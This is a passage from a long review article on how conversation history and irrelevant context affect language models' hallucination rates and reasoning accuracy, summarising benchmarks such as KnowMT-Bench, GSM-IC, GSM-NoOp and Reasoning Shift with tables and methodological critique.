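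The larger problem is that the questions change from turn to turn. For law, the second model is instructed to write a specific follow-up focused on precedents, cases or principles, so a conversation that opens with whether a court would admit a witness's testimony might continue with a request for the leading cases. Fan and colleagues found that models struggle with niche facts, so the error rate could rise simply because the questions became more detailed. Each model also received follow-ups written in response to its own replies, so two models' third turns are not strictly comparable.

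The researchers explain the fall in coding in a similar way. Coding conversations tend to start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to one function or one slow query, which leaves less room for invented code. The scoring probably contributes too, because one invented library is enough for the judge to count the whole reply as hallucinated. One opening question asks for five Scala libraries that implement a gossip protocol, which computers in a cluster use to share information. If each library independently had a 10% chance of being invented, the judge would flag 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, of such replies, but only 10% of replies that name one library. The rate would then fall as the requests narrowed, even if the model were just as likely to invent each library.

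So these trends, whether rising or falling, are weak evidence about how the conversation history affects error rates. A better test would reword each follow-up to make sense by itself and give it to the same model in a new chat.

### The same question, alone and after a conversation

*KnowMT-Bench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers to the same question asked alone and at the end of a conversation. It has 801 questions in medicine, finance and law, each of which makes sense without any history. One asks which two documents a driver needs to tax a vehicle in Northern Ireland but not in the rest of the UK. In the conversation version, the model first answers a question about how UK vehicle taxation has changed over the past century, then one about the current rules, and then the one about Northern Ireland. Conversations last two to five turns, and the model writes all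 of its own replies. The researchers tested 13 models, from GPT-4o and others of its generation to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which they added in a 2026 revision of the paper.

Annotators divided each question's reference answer into the facts a good answer must contain, on average between five and six per question. A language model splits the tested model's answer into single statements. A judge model then decides whether the reference answer supports each statement, contradicts it or does neither. It also decides whether the tested model's answer supports or contradicts each reference fact. Two scores are calculated from these judgments.

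- The factual score is 2pr / (p + r), where p (precision) is the share of the answer's statements that the reference supports, and r (recall) is the share of reference facts that the answer covers.
- The hallucination score uses the same formula, but p is the share of the answer's statements that contradict the reference, and r is the share of reference facts that the answer contradicts.

Both are calculated per question and then averaged. The factual score can fall without any loss of accuracy. Suppose the reference for the vehicle question has four facts, and the model's answer contains ten statements, three of which match three of those facts. Precision is 0.3, recall is 0.75 and the factual score is about 43%. After a conversation, the model gives the same three facts among fifteen statements because it adds some background on vehicle tax. Recall stays at 0.75, but precision drops to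 0.2 and the score to about 32%, even though every statement may be true.

The hallucination score has the opposite weakness. It counts only statements that contradict the reference, so it misses false statements about things the reference doesn't mention. After conversations, the reference supported 29% of GPT-4o's statements and contradicted under 4%. The remaining two thirds may be true or false. This is also why the benchmark's rates of contradicted statements, mostly 3% to 5%, look much lower than the rates that Fan and colleagues report, which include unsupported statements.

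### Longer answers, with most of the facts still there

Twelve of the 13 models had a lower factual score when the question came after a conversation than when it was asked alone, and the drop was statistically significant for nine. The table shows seven of the models. Each cell gives the figure for the question alone, then the figure for the question after a conversation.

| Model | Factual score | Reference facts covered | Statements supported | Statements contradicted |
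|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.0 → 28.1 | 41.9% → 42.6% | 32.2% → 29.2% | 3.5% → 3.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.2 → 27.9 | 57.4% → 55.4% | 24.3% → 24.1% | 3.4% → 3.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 24.3 → 19.5 | 49.0% → 48.9% | 21.0% → 15.8% | 3.9% → 4.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.1 → 21.4 | 41.4% → 41.1% | 23.9% → 20.5% | 5.0% → 5.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.4 → 22.1 | 57.0% → 51.7% | 18.1% → 17.7% | 3.3% → 4.8% |
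| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.9 → 17.7 | 34.3% → 36.3% | 20.9% → 16.2% | 4.7% → 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.4 → 18.7 | 33.3% → 35.3% | 20.6% → 19.1% | 12.0% → 7.1% |

For most models, the factual score dropped after a conversation because the answers contained more statements outside the reference. Precision fell for all 13 models, but eight covered more of the reference facts, and only the two Gemini models lost more than about one percentage point of coverage. The paper nevertheless describes the drop as a decline in factual recall when it discusses the significance tests. The longer replies make useful facts harder to find, but the extra statements are hallucinations only if they are false.

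The evidence for additional false claims is weaker. The hallucination score rose for 11 of the 13 models, but significantly for only three: Gemini 2.5 Pro (3.0 to 4.3), Llama 3.3 70B (3.5 to 4.3) and QwQ 32B (2.8 to 3.9). An effect on the other models can't be ruled out, because most questions score zero with and without the conversation, which leaves few differences to test. If the models were independent, the probability of 11 rises out of 13 by chance would be about 0.01, but they all answered the same questions and several belong to the same family.

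The two halves of the hallucination score also moved differently. The share of statements that contradict the reference rose for eight models and fell for five, while the share of reference facts that the answer contradicts rose for 12 of the 13. Longer answers would explain this, because they give a model more opportunities to contradict the reference even if each statement is no more likely to be wrong. For the same answers, a response-level rate would therefore probably show more harm from conversation than a claim-level rate.

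Differences this small depend on the judge and the choice of questions. Chen and colleagues rescored four models with GPT-4o as the judge. The factual scores were still lower after conversations, but the hallucination score for GPT-4o itself fell slightly, from 3.4 to 3.1, whereas it had risen slightly under the original judge. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the hallucination score rose from 1.4 to 2.2 in medicine and fell from 2.3 to 2.1 in finance. But in medicine, the score for HuatuoGPT, a version of that model with further medical training, fell from 2.3 to 1.4.

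### Conversations with corrected or planted replies

A conversation makes the context longer and may also add mistakes to it. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues first varied how much of the history Qwen 2.5 7B received before the final question. With more history, the model used more tokens per correct fact and its factual score fell slightly, but its hallucination score showed no clear trend. Length seems to explain the wordiness better than it explains any false claims.

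For 100 finance questions, the researchers then replaced all of the model's earlier replies with correct, sourced ones written by people. Qwen 2.5 7B did better on both scores than it had after its own replies, and also better than it had with the question alone. The second result makes the experiment harder to interpret, because removing errors from a history should at most undo the harm they caused. Any further gain must come from something else, such as useful information in the human-written replies or a concise style that the model copied, which would raise its precision.

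The TriviaQA chats gave the opposite result. All seven models made more errors when the history contained correct replies than when it contained their own. The earlier TriviaQA questions were unrelated to the next one, so correct replies couldn't help answer it, whereas the earlier questions in the finance conversations led up to the last one. A correct history may help when it is relevant and in the form the final answer should take, and may do harm when it is neither.

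The most direct test planted errors. Chen and colleagues selected 85 questions on which GPT-4o, asked alone, had a factual score of at least 60% and a hallucination score of zero. They then replaced the previous turn of the conversation with one of three things:

- something correct but unrelated to the question;
- something incorrect and unrelated;
- something incorrect and related.

The factual score fell and the hallucination score rose from the first to the third, and the related errors were by far the most harmful. The paper presents these results in charts, without exact figures.

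Part of the change from the baseline comes from how the questions were selected. A model with a hallucination score of zero on every selected question cannot improve, so any disturbance that changes its answers will tend to raise the average. The factual score has a similar bias, because GPT-4o had done unusually well on the selected questions. The comparison between the three histories doesn't have this problem, because each uses the same 85 questions. It is good evidence that a related error does more harm than an unrelated one, at least for this 2024 model. This agrees with the experiments on single questions, where false passages about the question misled models most.

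The experiment is weaker evidence of how often a model's own errors worsen its later answers, because the researchers chose the errors. On that question, Chen and colleagues report only correlations. Better intermediate replies went with better final answers, with r = 0.36 for the factual score and r = 0.25 for the hallucination score. These correlations correspond to about 13% and 6% of the variation in the final scores. Even these figures may overstate the influence of the history, since a harder topic could worsen both the intermediate replies and the final answer.

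When histories were exchanged between models, weaker models improved on both the hallucination and factual scores if they continued from GPT-4o's replies. When GPT-4o continued from the replies of Qwen 2.5 7B, its hallucination score rose considerably but, surprisingly, so did its factual score. Bad replies in the history can therefore change how much a model says and how cautiously it says it, as well as making it hallucinate more.

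The layout of the history has a similar effect. In another variant, the researchers put the earlier turns and the final question into a single long message, keeping the words but removing the chat format. The factual score rose above even that of the question alone, and the hallucination score rose too. Chen and colleagues suggest that the chat format makes models more cautious and wordy. Whatever the reason, pasting an old conversation into one prompt does not reproduce what happens in a chat.

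### Filtering the history and looking things up

The remedies that Chen and colleagues tried also provide some evidence about the cause. They had Qwen 2.5 32B select the relevant parts of the conversation before answering.

| Qwen 2.5 32B | Factual score | Hallucination score | Tokens per correct fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 22.9 | 2.8 | 365 |
| After the full conversation | 22.1 | 3.1 | 434 |
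| After a selection from the conversation | 24.1 | 3.2 | 319 |
| After a summary of the conversation | 24.1 | 3.3 | 259 |
| After the full conversation, with self-revision | 19.8 | 2.9 | 525 |

Selecting or summarising made the answers more compact and raised the factual score above its level without a conversation, but didn't improve the hallucination score. Only asking the model to revise its own answer noticeably lowered the hallucination score, but it also lowered the factual score. If contradictions and padding had the same cause, one would expect the same remedy to reduce both, so they may have different causes.

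Searching for documents had a much larger effect. When the system searched at every turn, Qwen 2.5 7B's factual score after a conversation rose from 17.7 to 41.0, and its hallucination score fell from 3.8 to 2.0. With search and the question alone, the scores were almost the same, at 40.8 and 1.9. The search was easier than a real one because it covered only the documents behind the benchmark's reference answers. It worked less well when the query at each turn was the whole conversation instead of the latest question, with a factual score of 37.8 and a hallucination score of 2.4. A cluttered history can therefore affect an answer indirectly, by making the search return less useful text.

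### Requests that arrive in pieces

The questions in KnowMT-Bench are complete in themselves, but people often explain what they want bit by bit. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested 15 models on such requests in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. They split complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In a school maths problem, for example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then says in later messages how many snowballs Jay makes per hour, how many he wants and how many melt.

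Scores were on average 39% lower, in relative terms, than with the complete instruction. As a control, the researchers also put all the pieces into one message as a list. The models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording itself lowered scores only slightly. The table gives GPT-4o's scores out of 100 and what each measures.

| Task | What the score measures | Complete | Pieces in one message | Pieces over several turns |
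|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | Whether the code works | 88.4 | 82.9 | 61.3 |
| Database query | Whether the query is correct | 93.6 | 91.7 | 42.3 |
| Calls to other software | Match with the correct call | 96.1 | 97.1 | 65.0 |
| School maths | Correct number | 93.8 | 91.9 | 67.9 |
| Caption for a table | Word overlap with a reference | 42.1 | 32.2 | 20.5 |
| Summary of about 20 documents | Coverage and accuracy of citations | 23.9 | 23.9 | 10.6 |

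Laban and Hayashi measured lost task performance, and none of these measures is a hallucination rate. The summary score comes closest because it includes citation accuracy, but it also includes coverage, so a model could lose points merely by leaving things out.

Laban and Hayashi's explanation nevertheless involves something close to hallucination. Models often attempt a full answer before they have all the information, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely on that attempt in later turns. Laban and Hayashi suggest that a model can confuse the user's requirements with ones from its own replies. If it tells the user that Jay makes 30 snowballs an hour when nobody has given a number, it is hallucinating, because nothing in the conversation supports the claim, but it isn't hallucinating if it says that it is assuming 30. The published scores don't separate these two cases, but counting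 each in the existing transcripts would show how much of the loss comes with hallucination.

A smaller experiment gives the best evidence that the earlier conversation lowers scores by itself. After the last piece, the simulated user repeated all the pieces in one message and the model tried again. As in the control, the model had everything it needed in a single message, but now a conversation came before it. Across the first four tasks in the table, GPT-4o scored 76.6 in this condition and 90.9 in the control, and GPT-4o mini scored 66.5 and 84.4. Missing information can't explain these gaps of 14 and 18 points. The model's earlier attempts are the most likely cause, but the experiment didn't test this directly by removing them and keeping the user's messages.

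The results also varied far more between runs. The researchers ran each conversation ten times and compared a model's best runs (the 90th percentile) with its worst (the 10th). The best-case score fell by 16% in conversations, while the gap between best and worst more than doubled, to about 50 points, so the same model with the same information could succeed or fail depending on how the conversation went. Turning off random word choice for both the model and the simulated user still left a gap of around 30 points for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Even with that setting, the systems don't behave identically every time, and a small difference in an early reply can lead to a different conversation.

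All 15 models predate the summer of 2025. The strongest models lost about as large a share of their performance as the weakest, and the two that write reasoning traces, o3 and DeepSeek R1, lost 36% and 39%. Real users seldom split a request into parts as small as those in the simulation, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less reliable even when the request came in just two parts.

### Changes of topic and task

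In all these conversations, the earlier turns relate to the final question, but chats also change subject without warning. Chen and colleagues simulated this with Qwen 2.5 7B by placing a question from another field at the start. When only that question came before the final one, the scores barely changed. The factual score went from 19.9 to 19.5 and the hallucination score from 3.5 to 3.4. When it came before a whole conversation, both scores rose, the hallucination score from 3.8 to 4.8 and the factual score from 17.7 to 20.5.

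That increase in hallucination is about as large as the statistically significant increases in other models, but the paper reports no test for it, and it comes from one small model. It also fits the earlier pattern in which a disturbance made a model give both more correct facts and more contradictions. Judged by the factual score alone, changing the subject would have seemed to help.

These results and the flat error rates in the TriviaQA chats suggest that an unrelated topic does little harm on average in question answering, although neither experiment could easily detect a small effect.

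A change of task may have a larger effect, as in the 2024 experiments by Gupta and colleagues, but those experiments measured only accuracy. A wrong letter on a multiple-choice algebra question could come from a calculation error or from the format of the previous task, and neither necessarily involves a false statement of fact. The experiments also used GPT-4 and other models of its time, which are now several generations old, so we can't use the results to estimate the rate of context-induced hallucination in a current model.

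### Conversation that isn't question answering

Every experiment described here that altered a conversation and then counted false claims used question answering over several turns, as did the three citation subjects in HalluHard. The tasks that Laban and Hayashi used are more varied, but they end in a product such as a program or a caption, and the score is for that product. None of these studies includes role-play or casual conversation, such as talking about a hobby or the user's day.

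Older conversational datasets don't fill the gap either. Chen and colleagues compare their benchmark with eight conversational ones, all built around questions. TopiOCQA's conversations switch topic and average 12 turns, but its reference answers average only about 12 words.

*DiaHalu* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is one benchmark of hallucination in dialogue. Language models produced conversations in several domains, and people labeled the hallucinations by hand. The labels cover false statements as well as problems of faithfulness, including incoherence and self-contradiction. These dialogues are closer to ordinary conversation than a series of exam questions, and the errors arose naturally instead of being planted. But the benchmark was designed to test whether a system can detect hallucinations. Each reply appears with only one history, so we can't tell from the labels whether the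 model would have made the same mistake with a different history.

Self-contradiction is a special case because it depends on earlier turns. If a model claims in one reply to have read a novel and in the next never to have heard of it, the second reply is a contradiction only because of the first. To study this error, it is useful to compare two histories of the same length and style, one with the earlier claim and one without.

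A baseline is easier to construct for chat based on supplied knowledge, such as a conversation about a Wikipedia article. The experimenter can keep the article and the user's latest message fixed, remove or replace the earlier turns, and count the claims in the reply that the article doesn't support. The latest message would have to make sense without the earlier turns, as the final questions in KnowMT-Bench do. Until someone runs that experiment on recent models, we can only extrapolate from question answering to casual or role-playing conversation. The extrapolation may be reasonable for errors about the topic under discussion, since a model processes its earlier replies in the same way whatever the conversation is for. It is less secure for the effects of style and caution, which changed even with the layout of the prompt.

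## Reasoning problems with irrelevant material added

Maths problems are easier to test with and without context than conversations, because a maths problem is complete in itself and has one right answer. A researcher gives a model the problem alone, then with added text that doesn't change the answer, and compares the scores. Suppose a baker makes 40 rolls and sells 25, and the question is how many are left. The answer is 40 − 25 = 15. If the problem also includes the sentence "Six of the rolls she sold had seeds on top," the answer is still 15, since the 25 already includes those six, but a model can now go wrong in several ways.

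- It may use the irrelevant quantity and calculate 40 − 25 − 6 = 9.
- It may invent a premise, such as that the baker also gave six seeded rolls away, and arrive at 9 as well.
- It may write 40 − 25 = 25 and stop, when without the added sentence it would have checked the subtraction and corrected it.

Most studies that add irrelevant material to reasoning problems score only the final answer. This measures lost accuracy but doesn't show whether the model invented anything.

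### One irrelevant sentence

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) built an early test of this kind, GSM-IC, in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and made hundreds of variations of each by adding one irrelevant sentence. When prompted to work step by step, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 72.4% of a sample of 4,000 altered problems, compared with 95.0% of the originals.

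Part of that fall may come from how the questions were chosen, as in the planted-error test on GPT-4o. The researchers kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved. The same model and prompt solved about 60% of ordinary GSM8K problems. Comparing the kinds of added sentence is more informative because the problems are the same. Accuracy was 80.7% with off-topic sentences, such as one about somebody's shoe size, and 63.1% with sentences on the problem's topic. The size of the added number affected accuracy much less.

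The model solved only 6 of the 100 problems correctly across all versions of the added sentence. This is a strict test because the sample had about 40 versions of each problem. A model with an independent 95% chance on each version would get all 40 right only 13% of the time. When the model tried each altered problem 20 times, at least one attempt was right for 99.7% of them, and a majority vote raised accuracy to 88.1%.

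In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) created GSM-NoOp by giving math problems extra details that seem relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

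| Model | Without the addition | With the addition |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Some of the added material is arguably relevant. In one problem, the question is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The donation isn't meant to affect the answer, but people don't normally put a condition in a question unless it matters, and a careful student might hesitate too. So part of the drop may come from how the models interpreted an odd question.

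Neither study included a harmless addition of the same length. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) added this control. Qu and Gomes rebuilt GSM-NoOp, because its creators had not released it, and wrote neutral descriptions that matched the misleading clauses in length and numbers. In Llama 3.3 70B, the neutral descriptions lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 points, and the misleading clauses lowered it about one and a half to two times as much. Neutral text without digits did not lower accuracy. A good part of the GSM-NoOp effect may therefore come simply from the presence of an extra number, though this result is from one 2024 model.

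### Bengali problems with several irrelevant quantities

In *†DAGGER*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (January 2026) ran a larger test in Bengali. They took 1,250 problems from two existing sets, MGSM and MSVAMP, and had a language model write three altered versions of each, with an average of 2.7 irrelevant quantities per problem. GPT-4.1 and a native speaker then checked that the answers hadn't changed, and 3,685 versions passed.

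| Model | MGSM, alone → altered | MSVAMP, alone → altered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 38.4% → 13.7% | 53.7% → 13.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.4% → 23.2% | 53.9% → 35.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 49.2% → 22.2% | 54.7% → 26.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.8% → 26.3% | 60.7% → 28.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.8% → 54.3% | 72.3% → 48.7% |
| Qwen 3 4B, reasoning | 82.8% → 62.9% | 78.2% → 63.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B, reasoning | 88.0% → 70.5% | 81.1% → 66.9% |

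The ordinary models lost up to 40.7 points and the two reasoning models lost 14 to 20. In relative terms the gap is wider still. The reasoning models lost about a fifth of their correct answers, while Qwen 2.5 3B lost three quarters of its correct answers on MSVAMP. The smallest drop, 3.2 points, belongs to Qwen 2.5 7B on MGSM, where the model had few correct answers to lose. (The paper's text credits this drop to Llama 3 8B, but the numbers in its table are Qwen's.)

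The three altered versions correspond to three types of distractor. For these, the paper gives only ranges of error rates across groups of models.

| Type of distractor | Example | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of object, different owner | The sister of a girl with 30 lollipops has 18 | 46–94% |
| Another property of the same thing | A man's daily 20-mile walk takes 1.5 hours | 24–81% |
| An event with no effect | A friend wanted three dozen eggs but didn't buy them | 27–86% |

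These figures include problems that the models would have got wrong anyway, which for Qwen 2.5 3B was almost half of MSVAMP, so they don't measure the drop in accuracy. The ranking of the three types of added material is still informative, because nearly every problem appears with all three. Quantities that belong to somebody else were the hardest to ignore. The study can't show whether Bengali makes the effect worse, since the researchers did not test the same additions in English.

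The reasoning models produced much longer outputs when the problem contained distractors. On MSVAMP, Qwen 3 8B's average output rose from 1,802 to 3,534 tokens. The limit was 7,168, so some of the lost accuracy may come from traces that reached the limit before finishing. One printed trace was cut off this way, but most of it was about an awkward sentence in the original problem, not the added one, so not every error on an altered problem is caused by the alteration.

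### Irrelevant rules in logic problems

Irrelevant material did less harm in a test using logic problems with meaningless symbols. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave 16 open-weight models a chain of four rules of the form "if X₀ then X₁", stated that X₀ holds, and asked whether X₄ is true. They mixed in between 1 and 128 rules about unrelated symbols. Most models' accuracy changed little with up to 32 irrelevant rules, and nine of the 16 models stayed at or above 95% even with 128. Llama 3.1 8B fell to 90% at 32 rules and DeepSeek R1 14B to 65% at 64, while the other five dropped below 95% only at 128.

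Each score comes from only 20 problems, so even 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 84%. A bigger weakness is that the right answer in this part of the benchmark is always "True", so a model that usually answers "True" would score well however many irrelevant rules were added. In another part, one rule contradicted the chain and the expected answer was "Indeterminate". All seven instruction-tuned models, which answer without a long reasoning trace, scored at or near zero there, usually because they still answered "True". The results are more informative for reasoning models such as gpt-oss 20B and Qwen3.5 9B, which sometimes answered "Indeterminate" correctly and also scored 100% with 128 irrelevant rules.

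*QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026), a harder benchmark, avoids this problem by using "True", "False" and "Unknown" equally often as answers. Its problems have chains of 5 to 20 steps and up to 20 distractor rules, which share terms with the real rules but never change what follows from them.

| Model | No distractor rules | 20 distractor rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 98.8% |
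| GPT-5.4 | 98.1% | 96.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9% | 76.6% |

Qwen3 32B lost 26 points. With 576 problems at each level, the drops for Gemini and GPT-5.4 could be due to chance, but Claude's drop is too large for that. This kind of distraction therefore had almost no effect on the best models of early 2026 but a larger effect on others from the same period.

The type of distractor may partly explain why the Bengali results differ from those of Islam and colleagues. A rule about unrelated symbols can't connect to the chain, but a sister's 18 lollipops fit easily into a sum about lollipops. GSM-IC shows a similar difference between on-topic and off-topic sentences, and in question answering, false passages have a larger effect when they offer a competing answer. The models and the difficulty of the problems also differ, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the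 type of distractor.

### Unrelated text and shorter reasoning

Text can also affect reasoning without offering anything to put into the calculation. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, published in April, gave five reasoning models the same problems alone and in three other conditions:

- In "Subtask", one message contains two independent problems, and the model must solve both.
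- In "Long Input", 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled as old data, come before the problem.
- In "Multi-turn", the problem is the second in a chat, after an unrelated one.

The experiments used 400 olympiad problems from IMOAnswerBench and 198 difficult science questions from GPQA-Diamond. For the problem alone, the tables give accuracy and, in brackets, the average number of reasoning tokens per problem. For the other conditions, they give the change in accuracy in percentage points and, in brackets, the change in tokens.

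| IMOAnswerBench | Alone | Subtask | Long Input | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 74.5% (28,771) | −12.1 (−30%) | −6.7 (−43%) | −7.5 (−40%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% (9,240) | −19.9 (−39%) | −5.7 (−32%) | −1.7 (−19%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% (24,180) | −9.8 (−28%) | −9.8 (−51%) | −4.5 (−18%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% (23,090) | −15.8 (−41%) | −2.5 (−14%) | −0.3 (−6%) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% (29,615) | −9.8 (−34%) | −4.0 (−21%) | −2.0 (+3%) |

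| GPQA-Diamond | Alone | Subtask | Long Input | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 85.1% (12,364) | −1.5 (−41%) | −3.0 (−44%) | −1.3 (−62%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84.1% (3,638) | −4.3 (−39%) | −1.5 (−44%) | −5.6 (−63%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.3% (10,762) | −14.3 (−31%) | −20.7 (−66%) | −5.8 (−58%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6% (12,927) | −0.2 (−39%) | 0.0 (−16%) | −0.9 (−74%) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 81.6% (11,121) | −10.9 (−31%) | −3.6 (−31%) | −8.4 (−58%) |

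The reasoning traces got shorter in 29 of the 30 comparisons and slightly longer in the other, Kimi K2 Thinking on olympiad problems in a chat. Accuracy also fell in 29 of 30, though often by too little for a single comparison to be conclusive. On the olympiad problems, accuracy fell most in the subtask condition, but the effect of irrelevant text is hardest to isolate there because the subtask adds work as well as text.

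Shorter traces did not reliably mean worse answers. The largest reduction, 74%, was for Gemini 3 Flash on science questions in a chat, where it lost less than one point. With text from Shakespeare before the same questions, gpt-oss-120b wrote 66% less and lost more than 20 points. The effect also varied with difficulty. When the researchers ran 30 of the olympiad problems 50 times each, the Shakespeare text did little harm on the easy problems and most of its harm on the medium and hard ones.

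Rodionov and colleagues tested whether the subject of the added text matters by replacing Shakespeare with lemmas and proofs from olympiad mathematics. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.5% with the lemmas and 64.0% with Shakespeare for gpt-oss-120b, and 68.0% and 67.8% for Qwen3.5 27B. The traces were slightly shorter with the lemmas. In GSM-IC, by contrast, on-topic sentences did much more harm than off-topic ones. A likely reason for the difference is that the on-topic sentences in GSM-IC gave a number that seemed to belong in the problem, whereas a proof of another theorem doesn't.

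This also fits the change in the length of the reasoning traces. In the Bengali test, distractors that looked relevant made the Qwen 3 models' traces longer, as the models reasoned about how to handle them, while obviously irrelevant text made the traces shorter.

### Less checking near the end

Most of the reduction in reasoning happens after the model first reaches an answer. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen3 32B reached its first candidate answer after 797 tokens when given the problem alone and after 698 when Shakespeare text was added. With the added text, the reasoning after that point was 36% shorter, falling from about 2,620 tokens to 1,680. Models normally use this later reasoning to check their work or try another method.

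A resampling test shows that the context causes some of this. Rodionov and colleagues took finished traces that Qwen3 32B had written with added text in its context, cut off the last 64 tokens, and had the model write 64 new ones with different amounts of Shakespeare before the problem.

| Result within the next 64 tokens | No added text | 128 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reasoning ends | 21% | 26% | 46% |
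| "But" appears | 46% | 38% | 20% |
| "Alternatively" appears | 17% | 11% | 5% |
| "Wait" appears | 11% | 10% | 5% |

The problem and the reasoning up to the cut were the same in every column, so only the added text can explain the difference. The model also gave higher confidence ratings when more text came before the problem. For traces it had written without added text, it chose the highest rating 62% of the time when nothing was added before the problem and 90% of the time when 16,000 tokens were added.

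The result doesn't hold equally for all models. Gemma 4 31B was no more likely to stop with Shakespeare in its context (16.1% in both conditions, for traces it had written with Shakespeare), although it was about twice as likely to stop after an earlier chat turn. Shakespeare still shortened its traces on these problems by about a third. The likelihood of stopping in the last 64 tokens can't explain this, so the added text must also affect earlier parts of the trace.

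The researchers then tested whether more checking would restore the lost accuracy by adding "Wait, let's check everything again." to the olympiad traces that models had written after Shakespeare text.

| Model | After Shakespeare | Extra check, text kept | Extra check, text removed | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.0% | 68.3% | 71.8% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 67.8% | 68.5% | 69.3% | 74.5% |

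A final check without the plays recovered most of the loss for Gemma but less than a quarter of it for Qwen. A late check may not replace the smaller checks a model makes while solving a problem, and one point here is only four problems. Still, Qwen's result suggests that something other than a missing final check went wrong.

Rodionov and colleagues found similar evidence when they fine-tuned Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on examples with irrelevant text to keep its reasoning traces long. With 32,000 tokens of unrelated chat added, the original model's traces shrank by 40% and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 94.5% to 89.1%. The fine-tuned model's traces shrank by only 9%, but its accuracy still fell from 96.1% to 89.8%. Shorter reasoning therefore explains at most part of the lost accuracy, and trace length is a poor measure of whether the checks work.

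### When a wrong answer is a hallucination

The broad definition counts every wrong answer as a hallucination, including "Oliver has 185 kiwis". It is more useful to count a hallucination when the model's reasoning includes a claim that the problem doesn't support.

Two outputs of Gemma 3 12B from the Bengali test show the difference between a hallucination and a reasoning error. In one problem, Jean has 30 lollipops, eats two and packs the rest in pairs, while a shop has another 50 for sale. The model wrote that Jean bought the 50 lollipops. This is a hallucination because the problem mentions no such purchase. In the other problem, a friend of an egg farmer considers buying three dozen eggs but doesn't. The model correctly calculated the farmer's weekly income as $294 and repeated that the friend had bought nothing, but then subtracted $6 for the eggs. This is a reasoning error because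 the model made no false statement about the story.

Qwen 3 8B's trace for the lollipop problem is less clear-cut. The model counted 18 lollipops belonging to Jean's sister as Jean's, but called this a guess. As in the snowball problem, an openly stated assumption is not a hallucination. But if the final answer doesn't mention the guess, the user isn't warned that the number is unsupported.

One added sentence can cause several kinds of error, as a GSM-IC problem shows. Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, so she spends $48 a year on soap. The irrelevant sentence is that her neighbour buys shampoo every ten months. With one prompt, code-davinci-002 invented the premise that Maria buys soap every ten months and answered $960. With another, it ignored the ten months but left out the fact that each bar lasts two months, and answered $96. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is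 LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, similarly found that irrelevant text in synthetic problems harmed both the choice of steps and the arithmetic.

The studies differ in which of these errors they can reveal.

| Study | Uses the irrelevant quantity | Invents a premise | Stops before checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | In printed examples | In printed examples | No |
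| Mirzadeh and colleagues | In printed examples | No | No |
| Qu and Gomes | Indirectly, from activity inside the model | No | No |
| Al Nazi and colleagues | In printed examples | In printed examples | No |
| Islam and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Zheng and colleagues | No | No | Partly, since they attribute many errors to too little reasoning |
| Rodionov and colleagues | No | No | Yes, in the resampling test |

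Al Nazi and colleagues also trained a version of Gemma 3 to list every quantity in a problem and mark the distractors before calculating, so that each answer shows any use of an irrelevant quantity. The 12-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the altered MSVAMP problems was 65.4% with this training, compared with 60.4% after the same training without the marks. But the model could mark a quantity correctly and still invent a premise by misstating what the quantity means.

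The Shakespeare experiment probably involves fewer hallucinations about the problem, though nobody has counted them. When Rodionov and colleagues read Qwen3 32B's traces, they found only brief mentions of the plays. In one, the model wrote that a maths problem might come from *Coriolanus*, then rejected the idea. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' padding experiment, in which most of GPT-5.4's new errors on exam questions were wrong calculations.

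Neither these experiments nor the reasoning scores that Lee and colleagues report show how often models invent premises. This rate would be fairly easy to measure, since the problem is short and contains everything the model is allowed to assume. A judge model could compare each statement about the story with the original text, for versions of the problem with and without the distractor. It would have to check the whole trace, because an invented purchase in an early step becomes context for the rest of the calculation, and every later sum can still be correct.

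## Errors located in single reasoning steps

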